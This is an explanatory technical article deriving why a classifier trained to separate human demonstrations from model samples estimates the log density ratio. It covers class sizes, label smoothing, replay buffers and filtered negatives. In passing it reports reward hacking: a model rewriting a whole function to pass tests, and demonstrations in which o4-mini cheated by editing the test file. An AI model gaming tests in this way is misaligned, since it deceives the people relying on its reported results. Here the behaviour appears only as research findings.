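# What a classifier trained to tell human demonstrations from model samples estimates: the density ratio

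## Background: learning a reward from human examples alone

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then, in a phase called post-training, shape how it answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training can use examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate, or rewards, which are numbers rating the model's own answers. Developers often have many examples but no rewards. They can then train a second model, a classifier, to tell human answers from the language model's, and use the classifier's output as the reward.

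### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these step probabilities, as Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on post-training. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for its tokens, the last of which is a marker that ends the text:

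π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.36. The symbol π stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers.

The product shrinks quickly. Two hundred tokens at 0.8 each give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and such a low figure reflects the answer's length more than any fault in it. Software works with logarithms instead, because a logarithm turns the product into a sum. For example, ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 = −1.02, which is ln 0.36. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that logarithms are used because their sums do not underflow to zero on a computer, and because whatever maximises the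 logarithm of a probability also maximises the probability. The negative logarithm also measures surprise. It is 0.22 for an event of probability 0.8 and 4.61 for an event of probability 0.01.

The human distribution, p_H(y|x), is the probability that the demonstrators write answer y to prompt x. The language model gives π(y|x) for any answer, but no one can compute p_H(y|x), because demonstrators supply answers without probabilities, and often only one answer per prompt.

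Real prompts admit more answers than anyone could list, so a small invented case is easier to follow. Suppose that the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" has only four possible answers, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Human distribution | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B: correct but casual, with a typo | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C: confidently wrong | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D: correct and thorough | 0.05 | 0.30 |

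These demonstrators write briefly, make typing mistakes and are sometimes wrong. The policy rarely makes either kind of mistake and gives long answers much more often.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer that someone wrote for it. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the probability that a model assigns to them. If the demonstrators wrote A once and B once, the likelihood of the pair under the policy is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the log-likelihood is −3.51. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. It uses the same loss function as the first phase of training, but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

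Averaged over the human distribution and with its sign reversed, the log-likelihood becomes the cross-entropy loss:

−Σ p_H(y|x) ln π(y|x)

For the table above it comes to 1.66. More than half of that comes from answer B, which people write often and the policy seldom does, so fine-tuning would mostly push B up, typo included. Even a policy that copied the human column exactly would not bring the loss to zero. It would still stand at 1.14, because the demonstrators themselves vary. The remaining 0.52 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

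KL(p_H‖π) = Σ p_H(y|x) ln [p_H(y|x) / π(y|x)]

KL(p_H‖π) is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Training the policy cannot change the 1.14, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers this divergence by the same amount. Sun and van der Schaar describe supervised fine-tuning in these terms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The order of the two distributions matters, because KL(p_H‖π) grows when the policy rarely gives answers that people do give, while KL(π‖p_H), which is 0.50 here, grows when the policy gives answers that people rarely do.

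### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy itself samples an answer, some procedure assigns it a reward R(x, y), and the update changes log π(y|x) in proportion to how far that reward is above or below a baseline, commonly the average reward. Suppose a correct answer to the sky question gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The policy's average reward is then 0.95. The rewards for A, B and D are each 0.05 above the average and the reward for C is 0.95 below it, so training sharply lowers C's log-probability on the few occasions when the policy samples it. Training doesn't separate B from D, since both are correct.

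Most rewards stand in for something the developer cannot measure directly, and a policy that pursues one without restraint tends to find answers that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and the weight β sets the size of the charge. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

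### Reward models and preference labels

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by running unit tests on code or comparing an arithmetic answer with a known solution. For other tasks, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number.

The usual training data are preference labels. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices supposes that the annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

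σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A 2-point lead gives an answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. Training raises the log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. The loss is the negative of this log-likelihood, so it is 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. A preference-trained reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt, but as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next.

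The best-known early use of this recipe on a general assistant is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, on a set of about 13,000 prompts, and to rank model outputs on a second set of 33,000 to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT used the demonstrations only for imitation and derived the reward entirely from the rankings.

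### When there are only demonstrations

Preference labels take time and money to collect. Sun and van der Schaar add that the labels are noisy, and that showing users' data to annotators can breach privacy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that tasks with an automatic check are fairly scarce, while many fields without one have abundant expert answers, such as highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange. This argument for learning from demonstrations holds when the demonstrations already exist. When someone would have to commission them, preference labels can be cheaper, since most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Sun and van der Schaar call collecting demonstrations from users at scale prohibitively expensive.

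A developer with a stock of demonstrations could simply fine-tune on them and stop. Several objections to stopping there recur in the literature:

- Fine-tuning yields a model but no explicit objective. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, want a score that a developer can inspect, use to pick the best of several candidate answers, or optimise further.
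- A fine-tuned model learns to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early slip takes it into contexts that no demonstration covers, where further slips are likelier. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classical bound under which the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of an answer's length. At 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the growing term is 10 mistakes, against 0.1 for a learner that practises in its own contexts. That is a worst case, and the better figure assumes an expert on hand to correct the learner, which a fixed stock of demonstrations does not provide.
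- Many current models reason at length before they answer, and demonstrations usually contain only the final answer. To compute its likelihood, as Cai and colleagues note, one would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

Some developers do have an automatic check and want demonstrations to cover what it leaves out. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug fix that passes every test because the model rewrote the whole function. Such a fix is of little use to the programmer who has to maintain the code. Fine-tuning on human fixes produced small, recognisable edits, but they were not reliably correct.

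These developers all want to infer a reward from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so a method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

Ng and Russell set out the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw the main difficulty as the many rewards that can explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. They therefore preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. A human-versus-model classifier follows a similar idea, with the policy's own answers as the alternatives.

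### The classifier and its score

The procedure is short. The developer gathers prompts with human answers, has the policy answer the same prompts, and labels each human answer 1 and each model answer 0. The classifier D(x, y) reads a prompt and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is human. Damani and colleagues train theirs, as is standard, to maximise

E_human[ln D(x, y)] + E_policy[ln(1 − D(x, y))]

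where the first average runs over human answers and the second over the policy's. With its sign reversed this is again a cross-entropy loss, now for a choice between two labels. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is human and 2.30 if it came from the policy.

Before the final squashing into a probability, the classifier produces an unbounded number, the logit:

logit = ln D − ln(1 − D)

The logit of D is 2.20 when D is 0.9, zero when D is 0.5 and −2.20 when D is 0.1, and applying the sigmoid to it gives D again. In reinforcement learning, developers then use the logit or some other function of D in place of R. Some train the classifier once, and others keep retraining it as the policy changes. The demonstrations can also come from a stronger model, as when Wiliński and colleagues used answers written by GPT-5.1.

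No annotator judges any answer in this procedure. The labels record where each text came from, and the developer decides to treat the classifier's output as a rating. Damani and colleagues warn that a classifier working on raw text can pick up any statistical difference between the two sources, such as wordiness, word choice or formatting.

A classifier that separates demonstrations from model samples well also may not choose well among answers. Wiliński and colleagues' classifier for adult readers ranked a random demonstration above a random model answer about 83% of the time, and their classifier for children did so about 91% of the time. When the same classifiers picked the best of 16 candidates from a single model, a judge model preferred the pick to a random candidate in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for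 the choice to matter much. Similarly, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learned rewards that rise during training without any lasting gain in the share of unseen problems the model solves.

An exact formula gives an ideal classifier's score in terms of p_H and π alone. In the table, demonstrators give the wrong answer C more often than the policy does, and the thorough answer D less often. In the training data, C therefore appears more often under the human label and D more often under the model label. If the classifier then scores C above D, a user needs the formula to understand what the scores measure.

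## What the best possible classifier outputs

The formula comes from research on images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other, a generator that turned random noise into pictures and a classifier for telling those pictures from real ones. They also worked out what the classifier would output with unlimited flexibility and training data. Their proof applies unchanged to answers from a language model.

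### Minimising the loss one answer at a time

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the classifier sees one human answer for every model answer. Its expected loss is then

−Σ [p_H(y|x) ln D(x, y) + π(y|x) ln(1 − D(x, y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Each answer has a term of its own, and its score D(x, y) appears in no other term. If the classifier can give each answer any score whatever, the lowest total comes from minimising every term separately.

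For one answer, write p for its human probability, q for its probability under the policy and d for its score. The term and its derivative are

ℓ(d) = −p ln d − q ln(1 − d)

ℓ′(d) = −p/d + q/(1 − d)

The derivative is zero when p(1 − d) = qd, which gives d = p/(p + q). The second derivative, p/d² + q/(1 − d)², is positive everywhere, so this point is the only minimum. The best possible classifier therefore outputs

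D*(x, y) = p_H(y|x) / [p_H(y|x) + π(y|x)]

Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the denominator and leaves p_H(y|x)/π(y|x), the density ratio r(x, y). Its logarithm is the logit:

logit of D* = ln p_H(y|x) − ln π(y|x) = ln r(x, y)

A logit of zero means the demonstrators and the policy are equally likely to give the answer. Each doubling of the density ratio adds 0.69 to the logit.

Answer B to the sky question, the casual one with the typo, has p = 0.30 and q = 0.05. A classifier that scores it 0.5 has a loss of 0.243 on this term. The loss falls to 0.144 at the optimal score of 0.857, then rises to 0.165 at 0.95. Moving from the optimum to 0.95 slightly lowers the loss when a person wrote B but raises it much more when the policy produced B, which happens often enough to increase the total.

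If the demonstrators and the policy answer the same prompts, each prompt's frequency multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the density ratio, so it cancels.

### The same result from Bayes' rule

The formula also follows from counting. If we collect 1,000 human answers and 1,000 model answers to the sky question, then on average 300 of the human answers and 50 of the model answers are B. The probability that a person wrote a randomly drawn B is therefore 300/350, or about 0.857.

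Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, give the general form of this argument. With equal class sizes, the prior probability of each label is ½, and Bayes' rule gives

P(human | x, y) = ½ p_H(y|x) / [½ p_H(y|x) + ½ π(y|x)]

The class probabilities of one half cancel, leaving D*. Unequal class sizes would add a constant to every logit. The two derivations give the same result because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, training the classifier amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the probability of a label given the item.

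### The scores of the four answers

| Answer | Human | Policy | Ratio r | D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.455 | −0.18 |
| B: correct but casual, with a typo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.857 | 1.79 |
| C: confidently wrong | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| D: correct and thorough | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.143 | −1.79 |

Even a perfect classifier scores the wrong answer C 2.89 points above the thorough answer D.

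Answer A is the most common human answer, but its logit is slightly negative because the policy gives it even more often. A high logit means that the policy gives an answer much less often than the demonstrators do, even if the answer is uncommon among demonstrators. The average of the four logits, weighted by the human distribution, is 0.52. This is the KL divergence KL(p_H‖π), which supervised fine-tuning reduces.

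### Training on pairs of answers

Some developers present a human answer and a model answer to the same prompt as a pair. They then use the Bradley–Terry loss of ordinary reward models, with the human answer always as the winner. *Generative Adversarial Nets* scored each picture separately; *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) contains a pairwise version. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained language models this way, with answers from GPT-5-Chat in place of human ones. The classifier now produces an unbounded score s(x, y), and the loss is

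−E[ln σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y′))]

with y from the demonstrators and y′ from the policy.

Consider the pairs made up of answers B and D. The human answer is B and the model's is D with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The reverse happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If δ is the score of B minus the score of D, these pairs contribute

−0.09 ln σ(δ) − 0.0025 ln(1 − σ(δ))

to the loss. This is ℓ(d) again, with 0.09 for p, 0.0025 for q and σ(δ) for d. At the minimum σ(δ) is 0.973, so δ is ln(0.09/0.0025) = ln 36 = 3.58, which is exactly the gap between the logits of B and D in the table. The same steps for any two answers give

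s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = ln r(x, y) − ln r(x, y′)

All these equations hold together when

s(x, y) = ln r(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss thus teaches the classifier the same log ratio as the two-label loss, apart from that constant.

In the Bradley–Terry model, as Lambert presents it, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its own strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Here an answer's strength is its density ratio, which is 6 for B and 1/6 for D. The model only approximates annotators' preferences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading it as a claim that human values are literally a single number. For human–model pairs the model is exact, because the odds that y rather than y′ is the human answer equal r(x, y)/r(x, y′).

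The free constant is the one that preference-trained rewards also have. In the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the reward is likewise a log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two-label loss leaves no such freedom. Multiplying each policy probability by its density ratio gives back the human probability, and human probabilities sum to 1:

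0.60 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.30 × 0.17 = 1

A developer with pairwise scores can use this fact to fix the zero point. For each prompt, the developer averages e^s over the policy's answers and subtracts the logarithm of that average from each score.

In reinforcement learning, the constant cancels when the baseline is the average reward for the same prompt. But it matters if a developer interprets the sign of the score. *TAD* (2026), which trains a student robot controller on recordings of a stronger teacher controller, uses the logit from a two-label classifier as the reward. A positive logit means the behaviour looks more like the teacher's than the student's. The sign of a pairwise score can't be interpreted this way because the constant can change it.

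The zero point also means that the two-label loss needs a more flexible scoring function. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) studied both losses as ways to estimate the probability of y given x, with negative examples drawn from a fixed distribution that did not depend on x. In the limit of unlimited data, the two-label loss gave correct estimates only if the scoring function could also represent a separate normalising term for each context x. The ranking loss, which is the pairwise loss when there is one negative example, did not need that term.

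In practice the two losses can give different policies, and the experiments do not favour the same one:

- Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each loss. A judge model's average scores were 48.9 with pairs and 47.9 with two labels on prompts like those in training, and 47.9 against 46.4 on other test sets. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers got 47.5 and 46.2, so the two-label classifier added very little.
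- Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model*, compared their own two-label method with SPIN, an earlier method that uses pairs. The two-label method solved 31.8% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark against SPIN's 28.6%, and 36.6% against 31.7% in a coding benchmark.

The results probably disagree because the constant matters in one method and not in the other. Chi and colleagues trained a separate classifier, and their learning algorithm compared answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancelled. Xiao and colleagues had no separate classifier. In their method, as in SPIN, an answer's score is a multiple of the change in the policy's log-probability for that answer, so a drift in the overall level of the scores is a drift in the policy itself. During training, the demonstrations became more likely under the two-label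 loss but less likely under SPIN, even though the gap between them and the model's samples kept widening under SPIN.

### The logit as a sum over tokens

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens under both distributions, so the log ratio is a sum:

ln r(x, y) = Σ_t [ln p_H(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − ln π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})]

Each term compares how likely the demonstrators and the policy are to write the next token, given everything before it.

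Suppose answers A and C both open with "Because" and B and D do not. The demonstrators open with "Because" with probability 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the policy with probability 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the first token adds nothing to the logit of A or C. After "Because", the demonstrators give the wrong explanation with probability 0.15/0.65 = 0.231, and the policy with probability 0.05/0.65 = 0.077. The log of the ratio between these two probabilities is 1.10, so C's whole logit comes from the words that contain the mistake.

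A classifier that reads complete answers outputs only the sum of the per-token terms. To get the separate terms, a developer can train it on partial answers, cut off after the same number of tokens in both classes. By the same theorem, the best logit for a partial answer is the log ratio of its probabilities under the two classes. Each token's term is then the logit after that token minus the logit before it.

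The sum can become very large. If the policy gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the demonstrators do, each term is only −0.049, but the logit is −9.8. The policy is then about 17,000 times more likely than the demonstrators to produce the answer, though no single token is strong evidence of the source. A trained classifier may well not reach such values. *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2019) observes that with the pairwise logistic loss, the gradient becomes small once the gap between two scores reaches about 2 or 3, which effectively stops the gap from growing.

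### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the classifier can score each answer independently. A real classifier has a limited number of parameters and may miss some differences between answers. Suppose D is the only long answer to the sky question and a classifier can detect only length. Its best logit for each of A, B and C is the log ratio of their combined probabilities, ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31, while D's remains −1.79. These are correct log density ratios for length rather than for whole answers. The classifier in *TAD* likewise compares features extracted from the robot's observations, so its logit can reflect only what those features capture.

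The proof also uses exact averages over both distributions, which would require unlimited data. With finite data, a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorise the label of each training text, and its logits then provide little information about new answers. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks notes that the ratio estimate is subject to overfitting and underfitting, as in other supervised learning.

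Finally, the log ratio is finite only where both distributions give an answer some probability:

| Human probability | Policy probability | D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | positive | 0 | −∞ |
| positive | zero | 1 | +∞ |
| zero | zero | undefined | undefined |

In the last case the answer never occurs in training, so the loss doesn't constrain its score. Goodfellow and colleagues could ignore such items because neither source produces them, but they matter if a developer later uses the classifier on a different model, which may write answers that neither source would have written.

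A language model normally gives every token some probability, so the policy's probability for an answer is seldom exactly zero unless sampling discards unlikely tokens. The ratio is still hard to estimate from samples, because two collections of long answers will rarely share even one text, and the classifier has to infer the ratio from similarities between texts. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, warn that two distributions can overlap in principle while a finite sample has regions with many observations from one and almost none from the other, which statisticians call the density chasm problem.

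Developers can keep the estimates finite in several ways, some of which change what the classifier estimates. Uehara, Sato and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective*, found that one of their image-generation methods stopped learning partway through training. The problem went away when they estimated the ratio of the data distribution to a mixture of 20% data and 80% model distribution, because that ratio can never exceed 5. Unlike the logit, D* has a similar built-in limit, because it is half the ratio of p_H to the midpoint distribution m, the equal mixture of p_H and π.

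Label smoothing is another common remedy. The developer replaces the training targets 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.9 and 0.1, as in *TAD*. The best possible output is then 0.1 + 0.8 D*, whose logit lies between −2.20 and 2.20. For the sky question, B's logit falls from 1.79 to 1.30 and C's from 1.10 to 0.85, while D's rises from −1.79 to −1.30. The answers keep their order, but the logit no longer equals the log ratio. To recover the log ratio, a developer can subtract 0.1 from the output and divide by 0.8 before taking the logit.

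### Density-ratio estimation before language models

Statisticians were using classifiers to estimate density ratios well before 2014. Hines and Miles trace the approach to work by Qin in 1998, and Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan mention applications to case-control studies and high-energy physics. The alternative is to estimate the two distributions separately and divide one by the other, which compounds the errors in both estimates. For example, a developer could fine-tune a second language model on the demonstrations and treat its probabilities as p_H. If each token's probability were 1% too high, the ratio for a 200-token answer would be more than seven times its true value.

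Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, uses the same classification loss for a different purpose. The researcher knows the distribution of some artificial noise and trains a classifier to separate real data from it. Adding the log-probability of the noise to the logit then gives the log-probability of the data. A language model can play the part of the noise, since it reports its own probabilities:

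ln p_H(y|x) = logit + ln π(y|x)

For answer C, the log of the human probability is 1.10 + ln 0.05 = −1.90, which gives a probability of 0.15, as in the table. An ideal classifier and the policy together would give the human probability, which no one can compute directly from the demonstrations.

Recent work relies on the same theorem. Xiao and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the log density ratio between demonstrations and a language model's own samples, and treat it as a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a proof for imitation learning that also works by optimising the score at each point separately. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models that generate text by removing noise from continuous vectors.

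Cross-entropy is one of several losses that lead to the ratio. Another is the Brier score, which penalises squared error in the probability. For one answer it gives p(1 − d)² + qd², which is also lowest at d = p/(p + q). The hinge loss, also listed by Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan and by Xiao and colleagues, does not lead to the ratio. With an unrestricted classifier, its best score is 1 for every answer that the demonstrators give more often than the policy and −1 for every answer that they give less often. B and C would both get 1, so their scores would not distinguish a ratio of 6 from a ratio of 3.

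The losses that do recover the ratio belong to a family based on Bregman divergences. Such a divergence starts from a convex function F and measures how far an estimated ratio r̂ is from the true ratio r:

F(r) − F(r̂) − F′(r̂)(r − r̂)

The Bregman divergence is the error from predicting F(r) with the tangent to F at r̂, and it is zero only when r̂ = r. Hines and Miles show that cross-entropy corresponds to F(t) = t ln t − (1 + t) ln(1 + t), with the divergence averaged over the denominator distribution, here the policy. For example, a classifier that estimates B's ratio as 3 instead of 6 outputs 0.75 for B. The divergence is 0.24, and multiplying it by the policy's 0.05 probability of B gives 0.012, which is also the increase in cross-entropy on B.

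Other choices of F have the same optimum but penalise errors differently. Under cross-entropy, halving the estimated ratio adds 0.012 to the loss for B and 0.009 for D. Under least squares, where F(t) = t²/2, halving it adds 0.225 for B and 0.001 for D, so a model with limited capacity would mostly fit the large ratios. In most of Hines and Miles' simulations with widely varying ratios, least squares did worse than the other losses, and they suggest that it overfits large values. Uehara and colleagues found least squares the most stable choice for generating images, but in most of their experiments they capped the estimated ratio at 2, which removed the very large values that least squares weights most heavily.

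## How the choice of samples changes the ratio

The best possible logit equals ln r only if the classifier sees equal numbers of human and model answers to the same prompts, labelled 1 and 0. The model answers must also come from the current policy, and the classifier must read the whole text. Developers often break one or more of these conditions, sometimes on purpose. The best possible logit is then a different quantity, which the same minimisation gives exactly.

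### Class sizes

With n_H human answers and n_model model answers, each answer's loss term has n_H p where it had p, and n_model q where it had q. The best logit becomes

ln r(x, y) + ln(n_H / n_model)

Unequal classes arise easily in reinforcement learning, because many algorithms sample several answers to each prompt and compare their rewards. Damani and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt and have one human answer. Training on all nine would add ln(1/8) = −2.08 to every logit. The logit for answer B to the sky question would fall from 1.79 to −0.29, so the classifier would rate the answer as probably the model's, although people give it six times as often as the model does. To keep the classes balanced, Damani and colleagues train on one of the eight, picked at random. A developer could instead give each human answer eight times the weight in the loss, or subtract the shift from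 the logit afterwards.

If the reward is the logit, the shift cancels against a same-prompt baseline, as the constant in a pairwise score does. It does not cancel if the reward is D itself, which Damani and colleagues use for correct answers. With balanced classes, D is 0.31 higher for answer A than for answer D. With one human demonstration to every eight model samples, that gap falls to 0.07, while the gap between answers B and A falls only from 0.40 to 0.33.

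Class sizes also change how low the loss can go. The best possible loss is the entropy of the labels minus a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) gives as

w KL(p_H‖m_w) + (1 − w) KL(π‖m_w), where m_w = w p_H + (1 − w) π

and w is the human share of the training set. For the sky question the best loss is 0.58 with balanced classes and 0.30 at one to eight. The lower figure does not indicate a better classifier, since always answering "one in nine" already gives a loss of 0.35.

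### Prompts

Suppose that prompt x makes up a share h(x) of the human examples and a share g(x) of the model examples. The best logit is then

ln r(x, y) + ln h(x) − ln g(x)

A prompt's shares of the two sets cancel when both sets use the same prompts. But a developer might take human answers from a science forum and sample the policy on general chat prompts. If the sky question makes up 2% of the first set and 0.5% of the second, the best logit for every answer to it rises by ln 4 = 1.39, and the logit for A goes from −0.18 to 1.20. If a prompt occurs only among the human examples, the best logit is +∞ for any answer people give to it.

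This term also cancels when a developer compares answers to the same prompt, but it can still harm training. If the classifier can predict the label from the prompt alone, reading the answer hardly lowers the loss, so the classifier learns little about answers. The pairwise loss avoids this problem as long as both answers in a pair share a prompt. With the two-label loss, the developer can avoid it by running the policy on the demonstrators' own prompts, as Wiliński and colleagues do.

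### Label smoothing

With the smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1 from *TAD*, the loss on one answer becomes

−p [0.9 ln d + 0.1 ln(1 − d)] − q [0.1 ln d + 0.9 ln(1 − d)]

Collecting the terms in ln d and in ln(1 − d) gives the original loss again, with 0.9p + 0.1q in place of p and 0.1p + 0.9q in place of q. The minimum is at

d = (0.9p + 0.1q) / (p + q) = 0.1 + 0.8 D*

An output between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps the logit within ±ln 9, which is the earlier cap of ±2.20.

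The cap removes most of the differences among very unlikely answers. Two long answers with log ratios of −5 and −10 get smoothed logits of −2.14 and −2.20, so a policy would gain almost nothing by moving from the second to the first. One-sided smoothing, which lowers the human target to 0.9 and leaves the model target at 0, keeps these differences. The optimum is then 0.9 D*, and the two logits are −5.11 and −10.11. Logits still cannot exceed 2.20, and an answer that both sources give equally often gets −0.20 instead of zero.

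*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* and *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) both recommend the one-sided version. The second gives a doubtful reason, that if the model target is above zero, the best classifier will have a peak where the model often produces something that the data rarely contain. With targets 1 − a for the data and b for model samples, the optimum is b + (1 − a − b) D*, which rises and falls with D* as long as a + b is less than 1. Smoothing can therefore flatten the scores but cannot create a peak or change the order of two answers.

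### Which model answers serve as negatives

The denominator of the ratio is whatever distribution the negative examples come from, and this is often not quite π.

One reason is the sampling temperature T. Software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Damani and colleagues sample at 0.8 and Wiliński and colleagues at 0.7. If each answer to the sky question were a single token, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the probability of sampling B from 0.05 to 0.02. The samples would then contain fewer typos than the policy's probabilities imply, and B's logit would rise from 1.79 to 2.70.

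Another is the replay buffer, a store of answers from earlier in training. If a share w_k of the negatives comes from the policy at step k, the best logit is

ln p_H(y|x) − ln Σ_k w_k π_k(y|x)

*TAD* keeps the latest four batches to reduce overfitting to any one of them. Damani and colleagues draw half of their negatives from recent answers and half from a random sample of everything stored since training began. Without the older answers, a classifier can stop detecting a fault once the policy drops it, and the policy can then return to it. Wiliński and colleagues keep half of the weight on the initial training set and spread the other half over answers from the last 30 steps, with each step weighted 0.9 times as much as the next. If every step adds equally many answers, those from the current policy get about 5% of the total weight.

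With replay, the classifier's scores can penalize faults the policy no longer has. If training has moved the policy for the sky question all the way to the human distribution, ln r is zero for every answer. But if half of the negatives still come from the original policy, the denominator is the midpoint distribution m from the earlier table, and the best logits are 0.54 for B, 0.41 for C and −1.25 for D. Training on these scores would push the policy towards more typos and mistakes than the demonstrators make.

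Some developers also filter the negatives. Damani and colleagues have an automatic check on correctness, and give zero reward to any answer that fails it. They therefore train the classifier only on model answers that pass, so that it learns how correct model answers differ from human ones and not merely how to spot bad answers. If a share a(x) of the policy's answers to prompt x pass, each passing answer has probability π(y|x)/a(x) among the negatives, and its best logit is

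ln r(x, y) + ln a(x)

In the sky example, the check would reject C and pass the other 95% of the policy's answers. Using only the passing answers as negatives lowers the optimal logits of A, B and D by just 0.05. C still appears among the human answers but no longer among the negatives, so its optimal logit is +∞. This does no harm while the check sets C's reward to zero, but if a developer later used the classifier without the check, it would rank C, the wrong answer, first.

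The shift is larger on hard prompts, going from −0.11 at a pass rate of 90% to −2.30 at a pass rate of 10%, so scores from easy and hard prompts are not comparable. These figures assume that each passing model answer is paired with the human answer to the same prompt, as in the simplified pseudocode that Damani and colleagues give. If the developer instead samples one answer per prompt but keeps the human answers to every prompt, hard prompts become rarer among the negatives than among the positives. This imbalance adds a term to the logit that exactly offsets the differences in pass rate. With equal total weight on the two classes, every passing answer's logit then shifts by the log of the average pass rate.

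Damani and colleagues derive the properties of their reward using the standard D*, which has the current policy's unfiltered distribution in the denominator. But they train their classifier to tell human answers from passing answers sampled from a mixture of policies, so the derivation describes an idealised version of the method.

### Which texts serve as positives

The numerator also depends on which demonstrations the developer keeps. For story writing, Damani and colleagues kept human stories from Reddit that had high comment scores, so their classifier estimates a ratio whose numerator is the density of well-received stories. If the developer in the sky example discarded the incorrect demonstrations, C's best logit would be −∞ and the other three answers' best logits would rise by 0.16. C would then no longer rank above D, but the developer would have to know which demonstrations were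 incorrect.

The ratio for answers with a given error is proportional to how often that error remains in the demonstrations. In an arithmetic task where a model could cheat by editing the file that tests its solution, Damani and colleagues used demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which involved cheating. An ideal classifier that was given only whether an answer involved cheating would score cheating answers above honest ones if fewer than 10% of its negative samples involved cheating.

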